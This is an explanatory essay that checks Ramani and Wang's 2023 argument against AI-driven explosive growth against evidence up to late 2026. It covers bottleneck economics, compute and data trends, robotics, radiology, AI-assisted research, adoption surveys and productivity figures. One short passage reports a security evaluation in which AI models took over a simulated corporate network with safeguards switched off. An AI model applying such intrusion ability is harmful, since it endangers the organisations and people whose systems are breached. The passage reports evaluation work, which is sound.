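# How Arjun Ramani's skeptical AI growth thesis has held up since 2023

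## What did the essay claim, and how can its claims be tested?

In June 2023, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang published *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. They argued against expecting AI to sharply accelerate economic growth. Ramani was then The Economist's global business and economics correspondent and is now a doctoral student in economics at MIT, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Arjun Ramani*. Wang was a research engineer at Google DeepMind.

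Ramani and Wang did not claim much originality. They gathered the best arguments they had come across, pointed to the original works for details, and said they aimed to "simply temper your expectations". Mathers (2023), in *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical*, linked to the essay on a forum on 28 June and called it "pretty shallow", though mostly worth thinking through. The essay's title is stronger than its text. Ramani and Wang wrote that neither they nor the growth literature rule out an explosion of growth. They expected AI to matter in the way the internet did, and said breakthroughs might come "tomorrow, or not for a very long time".

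Ramani and Wang's doubts concern transformative AI, which they define as AI whose observed economic effect is a large acceleration of growth, whatever its test scores. Many AI laboratories aim to build systems that match or beat humans at every economically valuable task, and one could call AI transformative once it does so on some list of tests. Ramani and Wang chose not to define it that way because real-world impact may require tasks that nobody thought to list. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses the term differently, for AI that lets capital replace labor well enough to drive growth on its own. An economist could in principle detect that mechanism before growth moved much. Under Ramani and Wang's definition, nobody can establish that AI is transformative until growth has accelerated. This guards well against hype, but it also means that no capability,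 however startling, refutes them by itself.

### The three percent threshold

Trend growth of GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year, despite steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers. Ramani and Wang use this history as their baseline and argue that only strong evidence should make anyone expect something hugely different. US growth has been steadier still, at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026).

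Growth in a single year is weak evidence of a trend. The chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows US income per person falling in the Depression and recovering around the Second World War, yet a 2 percent line still fits the whole period since 1870 well. Growth can also look high just after a recession. If income per person falls by 3 percent and then rises by 5, the second year easily passes the threshold, but average growth over the two years is about 0.9 percent. Ramani and Wang never specified how many years make a trend, but a full business cycle is about the shortest acceptable period. The threshold also applies only to the leading economy, because countries behind it can grow faster by copying. Several in East Asia have grown by about 10 percent a year while catching up.

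GDP per person is a rough gauge of a technology's effect because it also rises when more people work or people work longer hours. Labor productivity, or output per hour, accounts for changes in hours worked, but it also rises when firms buy more machines. Economists therefore also calculate growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. Labor productivity growth roughly equals total factor productivity growth plus capital's share of income (about a third) times the growth of capital per hour. If capital per hour grows by 3 percent and total factor productivity by 1 percent, labor productivity grows by about 2 percent. The distinction matters here because a boom in building data centers can raise GDP before AI has made anybody's work more efficient.

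### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Ramani and Wang argue that AI's hardest problems limit its total effect, that major technical hurdles remain, and that social and economic hurdles would hold back growth even if the technical ones were overcome. Their argument depends mostly on the first claim, because it explains how spectacular progress in some fields could barely raise measured growth.

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Schubert's day, but their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep wanting what such slow-improving sectors produce, those sectors take a rising share of spending and hold back overall growth, which is known as the Baumol effect. Televisions and food have become cheap, while health care and education have not,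 and they take up more of each household's income. A bottleneck is a necessary step or sector that does not improve and so limits the gain from improving the others.

Ramani and Wang illustrate this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. They suggest that if AI makes writing 100 times as fast but does not speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. They do not show the calculation. Suppose that half of all labor goes into each product, that people need the two in fixed proportions, and that workers can move between them. A bundle of the two that used to take one hour of labor now takes 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 hours, so output rises to 1/0.505, or about 1.98 times its original level, and about 99 percent of workers end up in construction. Infinitely fast writing would add almost nothing more, since the half hour of building remains. If the writers could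 not retrain, output would not rise at all, because there would be no extra buildings to match the extra think-pieces.

Total output is very sensitive to the share of labor that AI can speed up. If AI makes 90 percent of labor 100 times as productive, output rises to about 9.2 times its original level; at 99 percent, it rises to about 50 times. The result also depends on the other assumptions. In a calculation by Jones that Conversable Economist reports as purely illustrative, GDP rises by only 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labor (half of the economy's inputs).

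The example leaves out speed. A one-off doubling adds about 1.7 percent a year to growth if it takes 40 years, and about 7.2 percent if it takes 10. The 9.2-fold rise works out at 5.7 percent a year over 40 years and nearly 25 percent over 10. The 10-year figure is close to explosive growth, which is about ten times the historical rate and is usually put at 30 percent a year for the world economy. Growth would be that fast even with a tenth of labor no faster than before.

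Even the slow doubling is a problem for the thesis, because adding it to the usual 2 percent growth would bring the total to about 3.8 percent, above the 3 percent threshold. Growth stays below the threshold only if AI's contribution replaces the gains from older inventions instead of adding to them. That could well happen, since Jones's February 2026 slides suggest that the great inventions of the past 150 years kept growth from slowing. But this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the bottleneck arithmetic.

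### From goods to ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds Baumol's observation into a growth model. Ramani and Wang quote the paper at the start and end of their essay. In the model, total output is Y = A(∫Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where Xᵢ is the output of task i, A is the general level of technology, and ρ is negative, which means that tasks substitute poorly for one another and those with the least output limit the total. Capital performs the automated tasks and labor performs the rest. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, forever. The automated share approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a steady rate and labor still earns around two-thirds of GDP, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

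Aghion and colleagues then apply the same formula to the production of ideas. The Gradient essay gives a simple example in which research consists of summarizing papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarizes instantly, a person still has to do the pipetting. In the model, a one-time increase in the automated share of research tasks raises the level of income but normally doesn't change long-run growth. Continuous automation raises the growth rate without making it explode. Under full automation, human researchers drop out of the equation and new ideas arrive at the rate dA/dt = K·A^φ, where K is capital and φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Ideas raise output, some output is invested in capital, and capital produces more ideas, so if φ is above zero, income becomes infinite in finite time. Even if that infinity isn't taken literally, automating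 all research tasks has very different effects from automating nearly all of them.

But if tasks substitute for one another more easily, with an elasticity of exactly one, automating a large enough fraction of them is sufficient for explosive growth. Ramani and Wang's claim that AI must transform all essential sectors and all steps of innovation therefore holds in the case that Aghion and colleagues consider the natural one, but not in every case.

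The economist Matt Clancy explains the same model more plainly in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that Ramani and Wang cite. In the model, innovation requires a great many tasks, and each takes 1 percent more hours every year because discoveries get harder. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year and the freed researchers move to the others, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent. Only much faster automation, or complete automation, changes this result.

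### The technical and social hurdles

The first technical hurdle is robotics. In 2023 fine motor control lagged far behind language models, and Ramani and Wang thought it "highly unlikely" that growth could greatly accelerate without progress in handling the physical world, which housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all require. They also listed causal reasoning, learning from little data, and the reliability that high-stakes work demands. They doubted that scale alone would solve these problems, since another tenfold increase in computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and good text might run out by 2026. Much human knowledge is also tacit. Experts cannot write it down or have never bothered to, so a system that learns from text misses it. Ramani and Wang conceded that some or even all of these problems might not need solving.

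Even if every technical obstacle were overcome, law, politics and habit could still slow or stop diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and intensive use. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could replace them, wholly or in part, has existed for decades. Regulation and complex physical processes also get in the way in housing, energy, transportation and health care, which together make up over a third of US GDP.

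Some automation also achieves little once adopted. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call a technology so-so if it replaces workers but is only slightly better than they are. Ramani and Wang described fast-food kiosks this way and suspected that the same was true of many early uses of language models. AI could even lower productivity. For instance, an opponent of a new building could use it to produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which a planner would then have to answer. People may also keep paying extra for what other people make or do, so that the Baumol effect persists even where machines could produce everything.

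Ramani and Wang insist that the hurdles work together and that clearing only some of them may not be enough. This makes the thesis robust but also a little hard to test, because it survives progress on robotics, data and cost as long as one serious bottleneck remains.

### The countercase

Ramani and Wang write in a footnote that "probably the best countercase to our arguments" is an exchange between Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the economist Benjamin Jones about Davidson's report on explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) starts from the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up, rather than from the last century and a half, when it was steady. Davidson explains the acceleration as a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Any number of factories can use the same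 idea at once, so doubling people and machines doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. The loop broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth has been roughly constant since. AI that can replace workers would restore the loop, because output can buy more AI labor. On this account, the record of three percent growth is a poor guide to a future with such AI, because it comes from a period when workers could not be manufactured.

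Davidson grants that a single essential task that resists automation could prevent explosive growth. He answers that people might eventually automate every such task or reorganize work to do without it, that partial automation could still raise growth sharply for a while, and that the rewards for removing a bottleneck would be huge, with one country being enough to start the process. On rewards, Clancy fairly objects in his debate with Besiroglu that the incentive to automate expensive human work has always existed, yet growth did not speed up. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent, based on a more than 30 percent chance of sufficiently advanced AI and a more than one-third chance that growth would then explode. In an appendix, he put the probability at about 30 percent. Both camps can accept the equations of Aghion and colleagues, but they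 disagree about whether the last tasks will be automated, and how quickly.

The reply Ramani and Wang heard most often was that AI would soon automate AI research, and that the resulting intelligence would overcome the other hurdles. They called this "a narrow path to tread". They answered that many of the same hurdles apply to automating AI research, and that even a highly intelligent machine would not be enough to automate all of research and development, let alone the economy. Trammell and Korinek give this some support. In the models they review, fully automating production dramatically raises growth by itself, while automating research alone may not. Ramani and Wang's answer is weaker for AI research itself, which happens mostly on computers rather than in laboratories. Apart from its need for chips and electricity, it is probably among the easiest kinds of research to automate.

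### Testable claims

Ramani and Wang gave no probability or deadline for their main thesis, so nobody can score the essay as a forecast or prove it right by pointing to years of ordinary growth. By contrast, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent, both assuming AI that can perform most or all human tasks. Ordinary growth up to 2026 would hardly distinguish the thesis from the case for explosive growth, since Davidson himself doubted that explosive growth would arrive within two decades of 2021. Jones's slides also describe simulations in which growth does "explode — but slowly", as automation removes the weak links one by one, and an economy on that path could look for a long time just as Ramani and Wang expected. An early break in the trend would therefore be strong evidence against their thesis, but the absence of one is only weak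 evidence for it.

The separate claims are easier to check, and two of them concern financial markets and AI risk rather than growth statistics. If investors expected great wealth or great danger soon, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) would rise. In 2023 Ramani and Wang pointed to low rates at 10, 30 and 50 years as a sign that investors expected neither. They also held that an uncontrollable AI would have to overcome the same obstacles as an economic transformation, so they considered bias and misuse more pressing. Jones disputes the parallel, arguing that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, because an attacker who hacks the financial system or a virology laboratory has to break only one link.

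| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Technical hurdles keep AI from doing essential tasks | AI does physical, tacit and high-stakes work reliably outside the laboratory |
| Diffusion is slow | Use becomes wide and intensive within a few years, in regulated and physical sectors too |
| Trend growth does not break | US GDP per person grows by more than three percent a year over a full business cycle or longer |
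| Low real interest rates show that markets do not expect transformative AI soon | Long-term real rates rise because investors expect AI to bring great wealth or danger |
| AI's gravest risks must clear the same hurdles as growth | AI causes, or comes close to causing, catastrophic harm while growth stays ordinary |

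## Which of the technical obstacles has AI overcome?

AI has overcome some of the technical obstacles that Ramani and Wang listed in 2023, but not others. Shortages of computing power and text have not stopped progress, and AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Machines drive and walk far better than in 2023, but they still do very little of the world's driving and manual work. Whether AI is speeding up AI research varies by laboratory.

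### Computing power

Ramani and Wang wrote that another tenfold increase in computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and quoted a judgment that this was "not practical". The quotation comes from *The AI Brick Wall* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and refers to a hundredfold increase. SemiAnalysis estimated that training a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Nvidia's A100 chips would cost about $300 million. A model with ten times the parameters also needs about ten times the text, so training it takes a hundred times the computing and costs about $30 billion at hourly rates. Even a million A100s would need over two years to finish. The cost reaches hundreds of billions only if a company buys enough servers to finish in three months.

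In a June 2023 forum discussion, a reader pointed out that the largest training runs then cost only tens of millions of dollars, leaving room for several tenfold increases. Wang replied that the figure needed more context but that the exact limit mattered little, because progress would still depend on regular scientific breakthroughs and more scale would not guarantee the right abilities.

Companies have since gone well past the tenfold step. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took roughly 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶, about 24 times as many. It estimates that the Grok 4 run cost about $490 million, based partly on vague public statements by xAI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the cost of the most expensive run has grown only about tenfold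 since GPT-4. So the tenfold step cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ramani and Wang were off by a factor of about a thousand. SemiAnalysis did better, because its 10-trillion-parameter run would need roughly 25 times the computing of Grok 4.

Ramani and Wang were right to suggest that "good old-fashioned human tinkering" might be more appealing than scale, though the tinkering worked faster than a reader of their essay would have expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Other companies were spending much of their computing on experiments to find better training recipes. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times GPT-4's total, according to an Anthropic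 statement discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

Companies now plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, though on fleets of data centers that also serve customers. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from a securities filing that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. The company lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17 billion, so the money could run short. An August case study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* nonetheless found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI has also judged that training runs of 2×10²⁹ operations will likely be feasible by 2030 if developers invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That sum would then buy nearly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, whereas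 Ramani and Wang thought it would buy ten times as much.

### Data

The essay in The Gradient also cited a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Epoch AI later estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The warning may still come true, but it matters less now because developers have found a source of training material that does not depend on people writing more.

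Ramani and Wang doubted that synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, could fill the gap. They cited research in which models trained on the output of earlier models got worse. A model that copies itself learns nothing new and repeats its mistakes. But a model can improve from its own output if something outside it can separate good output from bad. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out solutions, because the program identifies the correct ones. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will succeed about four times in 200 attempts, and has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

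In an early demonstration, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a version of its model R1 without human-written solutions, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its January 2025 paper reported that the version's accuracy on a US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

The method has two limits. First, the model must already be fairly close to solving the problem. If it succeeds only once in 100,000 tries, 200 attempts have a 0.2 percent chance of producing anything to learn from. Second, someone has to be able to build the checker. A program can test code or arithmetic, but nobody can automatically grade thousands of attempts a day at running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim, which are Ramani and Wang's examples of tacit knowledge. For work of that kind, the data shortage has hardly eased. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when staff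 tried six models, including the strongest public ones, on their own real work tasks in November 2026, none met the standard they set for employees.

### Human feedback and mathematics

Ramani and Wang expected people to remain a limiting factor in AI development itself. Millions of people were labeling training data in 2023, and one engineer spoke of paying up to $300 for a single Socratic dialogue. The forum reader objected that developers were already replacing human raters with models. Wang answered that reducing the number of people from many to one matters much less than reducing it from one to none. This follows from the bottleneck arithmetic, since one remaining human step can still limit the speed of the whole process.

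Developers have come closest to doing without human checking in mathematics, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. One result from 2026 concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly to large matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected that it could eventually be lowered to 2, the lowest conceivable value, because writing down the result alone takes n² steps.

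In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) with an exponent of 9/4, and on November 24 it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside researchers have re-proved the first result, and the second comes with a Lean formalization of the exponent. With this exponent, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. The exponent describes only very large matrices and ignores fixed overheads, so the theorem does not by itself make computers faster.

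It was one of several such results, including an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use also rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. People still have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. But limits on abstract reasoning no longer seem likely to be one of the bottlenecks.

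### Driving, walking and reading scans

For physical and high-stakes work, Ramani and Wang relied on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, such as building cheap robots and making enough chips, to get a 0.4 percent chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labor by 2043. They cited as a warning sign that "we've comprehensively failed to make AI walkers, AI drivers, or AI radiologists".

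Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' argument about self-driving cars is out of date. They had collected 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, and all 27 that had come due were wrong. They also cited investors' pessimism, noting that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was worth only $30 billion after 14 years of work. In February 2026 Waymo raised money at a valuation of $126 billion and said it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had written in a footnote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. General Motors, however, stopped funding its driverless-car company, Cruise, in December 2024.

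Driverless cars are still a tiny part of transport. Uber handled about 38 million trips and deliveries a day in the third quarter of 2025, and Waymo's rides equaled about 0.15 percent of that number. Each new city requires mapping, testing, permits and vehicles, so a company that has solved the driving problem in Phoenix still has years of work before it can replace most drivers.

How reliable such machines must be depends partly on whether regulators and the public compare them with an engineering standard or with human drivers. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets the standard for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours, and calls this impossible with current AI components. Human drivers don't meet it either. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, or one per 2.8 million hours at an average of 30 miles an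 hour. A self-driving car could therefore be much safer than a human driver and still fall far short of the engineering standard.

Robots have also become better at walking. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described robots with neural-network controllers that routinely tripped on flat floors. In April 2025 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra finished a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and 40 minutes, with a few battery changes. Manual dexterity is a harder problem. Ramani and Wang gave tying shoelaces as an example of a task that machines couldn't do, and most of the robots that companies buy do work that doesn't require such dexterity. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of which repeat set motions in places designed for them. The market-research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025.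 Robotics is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023, but it still limits what AI can do in housing, health care and manufacturing.

In radiology, by contrast, the software became good, but the jobs remained. Hundreds of approved programs can detect particular conditions, some more accurately than doctors on test images. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, and that average pay had risen 48 percent since 2015.

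One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on tasks like talking to other doctors and supervising scans. If AI made the reading instantaneous and changed nothing else, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). Growing demand for scans could absorb that gain without any job losses. Hospitals also have to deal with rare conditions, liability and rules that require a doctor's signature. So the prediction that radiologists would stay employed was right, but the claim that AI radiologists "failed" was too strong a judgment of the software.

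### AI research

On the automation of AI research, Ramani and Wang's "narrow path", the evidence from two leading laboratories points in different directions.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt (October 2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute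 to about 88 percent of code changes.

Both can be true. They concern different companies, which may use AI differently and have models of different strength. They also use different measures, and progress can speed up on well-specified tasks without speeding up on a broader index. Developers can build automatic checkers for well-specified tasks, so the acceleration should appear there first.

The 88 percent figure is also compatible with both small and large productivity gains. If AI handles the other 12 percent alone and the changes involving people take as long as ever, engineers would get through about 14 percent more work. If steering a change instead takes a tenth of the time that writing it used to, they would get through 11 times as much. Even an elevenfold gain might not speed up research much, because new ideas have to be tested on scarce chips, and faster coding does not make the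 experiments run faster.

METR's finding deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic also spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). More chips would have sped up progress with or without AI's help. Google DeepMind's account has also become less clear, since Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

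Explosive growth through automated research looks more plausible than it did in 2023. If METR is right, AI could double the pace of research without automating every step, at least for a while. But people would still do some of the work, and that is far from the full automation under which the growth models predict an explosion. Nobody has yet tested the second half of Ramani and Wang's objection, that even a very capable AI researcher would still face lab work, permits and construction.

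### Growth and danger

The forum reader also rejected Ramani and Wang's claim that AI must clear the same hurdles to threaten humanity's existence as to transform the economy, because AI could be dangerous without first causing economic growth. A terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt the model. The same reader granted that an AI able to threaten humanity would probably also be able to transform the economy, so the disagreement is mostly about the social hurdles. Law, habit and slow procurement hold back a useful product much more than an attacker, because an attacker doesn't need anyone's permission.

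In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models could take over its hardest simulated company network unaided, in tests with safeguards off and no active defenders. This supports the reader on the narrow point, since the ability did not require robots, planning reform or an economic boom. But polls in June and September 2026, listed by Epoch AI, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents, though both polls came before the newest models.

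The cyber results are evidence about the risk of misuse, but they do not settle whether AI poses an existential risk. A model that breaks into a test network on instruction has a dangerous skill, though this does not show that it would act against the people running it or that they would be unable to stop it.

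## Has AI spread through the economy and raised growth?

People have adopted AI very quickly and it speeds up some tasks, but by the latest counts only a small share of working time involves it. US GDP per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year or slightly less. Labor productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but the improvement began before ChatGPT, and AI's contribution is too small to identify in the official figures.

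### How many firms, and how many hours

About a quarter of US businesses use AI. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of firms whether they used it in the previous two weeks. For the period ending November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. When it began asking about any business function, the share rose from about 10 to about 18 percent, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the questionnaire, but the answers barely changed.

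Other measures of AI use are much higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 percent after weighting firms by employment. The unweighted share counts a three-person bakery the same as a national bank. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census figure with a household survey in which about 41 percent of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025. The household figure may be higher partly because employees can use a chatbot without the person who fills in the Census form knowing.

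*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but its data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who are not a representative sample. OpenAI reported the largest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), but that count is worldwide and includes many people who use AI for recipes or homework.

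Ramani and Wang's argument depends more on how many hours people use AI than on how many people use it. In The Gradient, they cited Comin and Mestieri's finding that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes in the twentieth century. Institutions can hold back intensive use long after everyone has tried a technology. Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who run the household survey, found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that workers spent 5.7 percent of all work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier.

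*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would get about 4 percent more work done in a 40-hour week. Use within firms is also narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

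All this fits slow diffusion, though institutions seem to limit the depth of use more than its spread. Firms have predicted their own adoption well. Around the turn of the year they expected 22 percent to be using AI within six months, and the July surveys found 21.5 to 21.8 percent. If law or politics had been blocking firms' plans, adoption should have fallen short. Even in health care, one of the regulated sectors that Ramani and Wang singled out, 25.3 percent of businesses use AI, slightly more than average. But a clinic that drafts letters with AI counts the same as one that lets software choose a treatment, and medical regulation mainly restricts the second.

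### Faster tasks

Ramani and Wang listed customer service among the uses of language models that looked like so-so technology. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer service in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data on 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

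The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, and it passed the habits of good agents on to beginners. So a model can pick up some of the tacit knowledge that experts never wrote down as rules, provided their work leaves a written record. The 15 percent gain is better than Ramani and Wang's description suggested, but it would add little to national output. Customer service representatives are a little under 2 percent of US workers, so the same gain for all of them would give a one-time increase of about a quarter of one percent.

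Software is a more important case, and the evidence there has shifted. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

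METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated that AI saved developers time. Those from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The first trial's finding that people judge their own time savings badly still matters, because most large surveys rely on such judgments.

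Payroll records avoid that problem. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including teaching, accounting and programming. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed measurably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems of late 2026.

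Time saved with AI may not raise GDP, for several reasons. A teacher who plans lessons faster may give pupils more attention or go home earlier, and neither adds to measured output. A programmer may finish a feature sooner but wait just as long for a colleague to approve it, which is the bottleneck problem within a single office. If every company writes better advertisements, they may mostly take customers from one another. Measured GDP can even fall when people get free advice from a chatbot instead of paying for it.

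Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from workers' own reports that generative AI saved 1.6 percent of all work hours in 2025. If firms turned that time into output, AI would have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or less than half a percentage point a year.

Few whole jobs have disappeared. In a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, cited by Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of respondents said AI had not changed their firm's total employment, 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

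### The official figures

Neither productivity nor GDP per person shows a break from past growth. The productivity figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and, for 2023, from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. Real GDP grew 2.9, 2.8 and 2.2 percent in the three years, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimates from early 2026. The population grew by between 0.5 and 1 percent a year, so GDP per person grew by less.

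| Year | Growth of labor productivity | Growth of real GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | about 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | about 1.8% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | about 1.7% |

Productivity growth reached 3 percent in 2024, but the 3 percent threshold applies to trend growth in GDP per person. Hours worked in business were flat that year while the population grew by about 1 percent, so the average American worked less and GDP per person grew more slowly than output per hour.

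US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Within 2026, annualized growth rose from 0.8 percent in the first quarter to 2.1 percent in the second, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), and to 3.6 percent in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). These increases are weak evidence of acceleration because quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was minus 0.9 percent in early 2025 and 5.2 percent two quarters later.

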